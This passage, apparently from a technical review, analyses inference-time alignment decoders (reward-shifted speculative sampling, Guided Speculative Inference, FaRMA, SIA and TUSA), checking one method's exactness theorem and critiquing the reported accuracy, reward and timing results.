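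Reward-shifted speculative sampling (SSS) changes the rules for accepting and replacing draft tokens so that the output should follow π\*. It needs two versions of the draft model, one fine-tuned on preferred responses and a second made by aligning the first further with DPO. Let p and q be the next-token probabilities under the unaligned and aligned drafts, and let w = π_ref/p. (This w is not the steering weight of earlier sections.) The aligned draft writes the tokens, and the decoder accepts each one with probability min(1, w). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, q · (w − 1)). If it accepts all K tokens, it draws no extra token from the large model, because that model's distribution is no longer the target.

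The intended probability of each token is q · w, which equals π_ref · (q/p). The logarithm of q/p is the implicit value function described earlier, so SSS needs no separate reward model.

### Checking the exactness theorem

Li and colleagues state that SSS generates every response with exactly its probability under π\*. The claim can be checked one token at a time. Let R be the total probability of a rejection and S the sum that rescales the replacement distribution:

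R = sum of q · max(0, 1 − w)

S = sum of q · max(0, w − 1)

The probability that SSS outputs a token is then

q · min(1, w) + (R/S) · q · max(0, w − 1)

This equals q · w for every token only if R = S. Since S − R is the sum of q · w minus one, the theorem holds only if q · w sums to one at every step. In ordinary speculative sampling, q equals p, so q · w is π_ref and always sums to one, but with an aligned draft it generally doesn't. The published proof assumes this condition without stating it, by replacing 1 with the sum of q · w in the calculation of the rejection probability.

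The two-token example shows the resulting error. The draft again gives "a" and "b" 50 percent each, and it continues after either token exactly as the large model does. It is perfectly aligned for the same reward and β as before.

| First token | "a" | "b" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned draft, p | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Aligned draft, q | 0.265 | 0.735 | 1 |
| Large model, π_ref | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1 |
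| q · w | 0.424 | 0.294 | 0.718 |
| π\* | 0.590 | 0.410 | 1 |
| Output of SSS | 0.706 | 0.294 | 1 |

SSS writes "a" too often, and 61.8 percent of its responses end in "d" when 66.4 percent should. When the sum is below one, as it is here, the surplus goes to the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the unaligned draft does.

For a perfectly aligned draft, q/p is the small model's value of the longer prefix divided by its value of the shorter one. If q · w sums to one at every prefix, these values satisfy the consistency equation with the large model's probabilities, so they are also the exact values for the large model. SSS is therefore exact when the two models agree on the value of every prefix, which is unlikely for models of very different sizes.

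Dividing w by the sum of q · w before applying both rules would correct part of the error. The decoder already has the three probability distributions needed for this sum. In the example, the correction restores π\* exactly. In general, it produces ordinary token-level steering with the small model's implicit values, which differs from π\* wherever the large model would continue the text differently from the small one. SSS only approximates π\*, most closely when the unaligned draft resembles the large model.

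The theorem also assumes a perfectly aligned draft, and Li and colleagues' measurements give reason to doubt that this assumption holds. Compared with fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, DPO raised the average reward of one draft model from 3.49 to 3.75, but lowered it for the other two, from 3.55 to 3.18 and from 3.59 to 3.45. The aligned drafts' implicit rewards ranked pairs of responses correctly 43, 54 and 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. To compensate for imperfect drafts, Li and colleagues suggest raising q to a power γ in the replacement distribution. The best γ for OPT-13B was below 0.5, whereas the theorem requires 1.

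### What SSS gained

The experiments used HH-RLHF prompts and responses of at most 128 tokens. The table gives the average score from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, with the time per response in parentheses. Best-of-N used 10 draws for Llama and 5 for the OPT models.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.13 (9.5 s) |
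| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 (7.6 s) | 2.00 (3.1 s) | 3.85 (14.9 s) |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 (58.0 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s) |
| TreeBoN | 6.44 (48.1 s) | 3.27 (25.6 s) | 3.61 (69.4 s) |
| CARDS | 6.41 (45.7 s) | 2.93 (12.9 s) | 3.35 (50.1 s) |
| SSS | 6.14 (10.7 s) | 3.88 (7.8 s) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

On Llama-3-8B, SSS achieved about 70 percent of best-of-10's gain in reward in less than a fifth of the time. On the OPT models, it had the highest reward.

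The OPT results are hard to trust, however. Ordinary speculative sampling samples from the same distribution as plain decoding, so it should have the same average reward. Instead, it scored 1.21 points lower on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B. The numbers come from a single run, so either chance variation is large or the implementation changed the distribution. Discrepancies this large could explain SSS's lead over plain decoding, which was 0.67 points on OPT-6.7B and 0.93 on OPT-13B. On Llama, the discrepancy was only 0.11 points, so SSS's gain of 0.51 is more convincing.

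The comparison also favours SSS in two ways. The competing methods used reward models no larger than the draft models, which had at most half a billion parameters. Best-of-N also appears to have generated its responses one after another, as in the earlier CARDS timings. If it generated them in parallel and each took 50 percent longer, best-of-10 on Llama would take about 10 seconds, slightly less than SSS, but would use far more computation.

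SSS was 42 to 65 percent slower than plain decoding on all three models. It called the large model 86 times per response on Llama, and 115 and 113 times on the OPT models, compared with 128 times for plain decoding. This reduction in calls was too small to offset the time spent on drafting.

Li and colleagues also compare SSS with two Llama-3-8B models that other developers had trained with DPO and PPO. These scored 4.85 and 5.62, below SSS's 6.14. But neither beat the unsteered model's 5.63, so they are poor approximations of π\*, and the comparison is little help in judging how close SSS comes to π\*.

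### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model and use the small model as a source of candidates. Their method, GSI, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is for problems that a model solves in written steps. It relies on a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions. For each step:

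1. The small model writes n versions of the step.
2. The reward model scores each version, and the large model computes the probability of each in a single parallel pass.
3. The decoder picks one version with probability proportional to exp(r/β) · π_ref/π_draft, where both probabilities are for the whole step.
4. It keeps this version if r + β · log(π_ref/π_draft) is at least 0.5. Otherwise the large model writes n versions, and the decoder picks one in proportion to exp(r/β).

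The ratio in the third line corrects for sampling the candidates from the small model. Suppose the whole response in the two-token example is one step, and the draft is the unaligned one from the table above. With one candidate, 30 percent of responses end in "d", as in the draft. With two candidates, the share is 42 percent, and it approaches 66.4 percent as n grows. The method saves time because a model can compute the probability of existing text in parallel but must write new text one token at a time.

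The ratio also catches mistakes that the reward model misses. In one problem, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 instead of 5.4. The reward model gave this step 0.998 out of 1, but the adjusted score was 0.148. At the experiment's β, this difference means that the small model assigned the step about 24 million times the probability that the large model did. The large model then wrote a correct version. But GSI can also reject correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

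### How much the guarantee covers

Geuter and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of π\* from GSI's distribution is at most ε for a single step if

n ≥ [(χ² + 1) · exp(2R/β) − 1] / (e^ε − 1)

Here R is the highest possible reward and χ² is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the small one. If χ² is 2, R and β are both 1, and ε is 0.1, about 201 candidates are enough. The experiments, however, used a β of 0.05, which raises the requirement to about 7 · 10^18 candidates. The largest n tested was 256. The average χ² was 1.48 for one pair of models and 3.91 for the other, but each estimate used 64 samples per step, which can easily miss rare responses with very large ratios.

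The theorem doesn't cover the rejection rule, for which Geuter and colleagues prove a weaker result about the average true reward. It also doesn't cover a full solution of many steps. Sampling each step correctly gives π\* for the whole solution only if the process reward model's scores match the exact prefix values, the same condition that applies to token-level steering.

### Accuracy and time on reasoning problems

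Geuter and colleagues tested GSI on four mathematics benchmarks and the science questions of MMLU. The table shows average accuracy when Qwen3-1.7B drafted for Qwen3-14B, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The approximate time per problem, in parentheses, is the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps. Liao and colleagues' reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD) accepts a draft step whenever its reward is high enough, regardless of the step's probability under the large model.

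| Method | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, soft best-of-n | 51.5% (4.7 s) | 56.6% (9.4 s) | 58.5% (26.4 s) |
| RSD | 57.4% (6.0 s) | 60.8% (11.2 s) | 60.9% (27.8 s) |
| GSI | 61.5% (8.4 s) | 65.2% (15.0 s) | 66.9% (33.3 s) |
| Large model, soft best-of-n | 67.5% (13.7 s) | 68.9% (20.7 s) | 69.4% (45.1 s) |

At n = 16, GSI was 8 percentage points more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model. RSD accepted 98 percent of the draft steps and gained much less. GSI took 26 percent less time than soft best-of-n with the large model at n = 16, and 28 percent less at n = 4.

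But a single draw from the large model, which comparisons at equal n leave out, was more accurate than GSI at every n and took less time than GSI with 4 candidates. Results were similar for the other pair, two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The large model reached 61.3 percent accuracy with 4 draws per step in about 5.8 seconds. GSI took 8.2 seconds to reach 60.0 percent with 16 candidates. With 256 candidates it reached only 60.7 percent, and was also slower than the large model with 256 draws.

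GSI is therefore useful mainly when a single draw from the large model takes too long. It also used three GPUs, one for each model. Geuter and colleagues expect a smaller reward model to speed GSI up further, because theirs took up much of the running time.

### Scoring every candidate in one call

FaRMA, by Rashid and colleagues, needs only one reward-model call per token to find the highest score among possible next tokens, whereas a conventional reward model would need one call per vocabulary entry. Its reward model requires special training, which alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on full responses. The second takes prefixes of preferred responses and penalises the squared difference between a prefix's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applied repeatedly, this penalty makes each prefix's score equal to the reward of its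 best possible completion.

The table shows results for TL;DR summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. A separate reward model scored 100 summaries per method.

| Method | Language-model calls | Reward-model calls | Average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 |
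| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 |

PPO also scored 2.05 and DPO 2.08, and both took 2 minutes, as did the unsteered model. On HH-RLHF dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter base model, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PPO 1.92, a difference well within the error, but FaRMA took 5 minutes and PPO took 2. Halving the size of the reward model cut FaRMA's time to 3 minutes but lowered its score to 1.41, not far above the unsteered model's 1.18.

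To get this speed, developers have to train a special reward model that shares the base model's vocabulary, instead of using an existing one. FaRMA also isn't designed to sample from π\*. In the two-token example, the best completions of "a" and "b" both end in "d", so "a" and "b" get the same score. The decoder therefore doesn't steer the first token, and 58 percent of responses end in "d", the same as when the whole reward is applied at the last token.

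Rashid and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a prefix score shouldn't depend on the base model, which the method is meant to improve. But the steered decoder still draws its tokens from the base model's probabilities, so an excellent completion that the base model almost never writes is of little use unless steering is very strong. Taking a maximum also favours tokens whose scores are overestimated.

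### Steering only at uncertain tokens

In sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), Hu and colleagues' method for selective steering, the decoder calls the scorer only when the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it samples directly from the base model.

Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of choosing where to steer. Random positions always did worse. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for safety when few tokens were steered, but steering more of them didn't help further, and the method did poorly on helpfulness. Rules based on the model's attention patterns were less consistent than entropy. The best entropy threshold was close to 1 nat across models and goals. At that threshold, safety required steering a larger share of tokens because harmful prompts made the base model less certain.

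Nearly all the models did best when SIA steered between 20 and 80 percent of the tokens. Steering about 20 percent usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering 20 to 40 percent let the Qwen3 base models match their officially fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Combining SIA with best-of-N achieved the same quality as best-of-N alone with 3 to 6 times fewer language-model calls, though the scorer needed extra memory.

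Skipping tokens that the base model predicts confidently is reasonable when steering would rarely change them. If the base model gives one token a probability of 99 percent, a ninefold bonus for the alternative raises its probability only from 1 to 8 percent. But many such omissions add up, and a token predicted confidently can still be the one that matters. In the two-token example, the entropy is 0.50 nats at the first token, 0.69 after "b" and 0.33 after "a". With a threshold of 0.4, the decoder doesn't steer after "a", and only 43 percent of responses end in "d" instead of 66 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens with low entropy can have large effects later, and that uncertain ones may not be important.

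Their scorer learns from a loss that compares the reward of a response with the average score of its prefixes, whereas older methods compare the reward with each prefix score separately. The new loss did better in their tests, raising the average reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general instructions from 3.13 to 5.53. But many sets of prefix scores have the same average, so the loss alone doesn't determine which prefixes contributed to the reward.

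The base model's entropy also does not show whether the scorer is reliable at that point. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* that small guiding models were uncertain about the vast majority of tokens. Their method, TUSA, steers only when the guide is confident and the token carries meaning. It skipped about half of the steering steps, and its responses won up to 15.6 percent more preference comparisons on safety and up to 12 percent more on general quality than responses steered at every token.

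### Small models on unfamiliar tasks

SSS depends most heavily on what the aligned draft model has learned, because that model is its only source of preferences. Li and colleagues warn that a draft aligned for one task may do poorly on others. They used the same dataset for alignment and evaluation, so their tests don't show how much worse it would do. A developer who adds a new task may have to align the draft again, which takes much less computation than aligning the large model but still requires suitable comparisons.

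SIA's scorers seem to guide larger models well on familiar kinds of prompts. Hu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with a 4-billion-parameter scorer and got strong results, often while steering a smaller share of tokens than before. This shows that the scorers can transfer to larger models, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to new tasks.

GSI's results provide some evidence about new tasks, although they concern the small model's ability more than its preferences. On MATH500, the small Qwen2.5-Math model's drafts were good enough for GSI to match the large model at n = 256, and both scored 84.1 percent. On the science questions from MMLU, where the same draft model often wrote nonsense with stray Chinese and Korean characters, GSI scored 50.7 percent and the large model 57.3. GSI's accuracy on these questions fell from 54.1 to 50.7 percent when n rose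 from 4 to 256.
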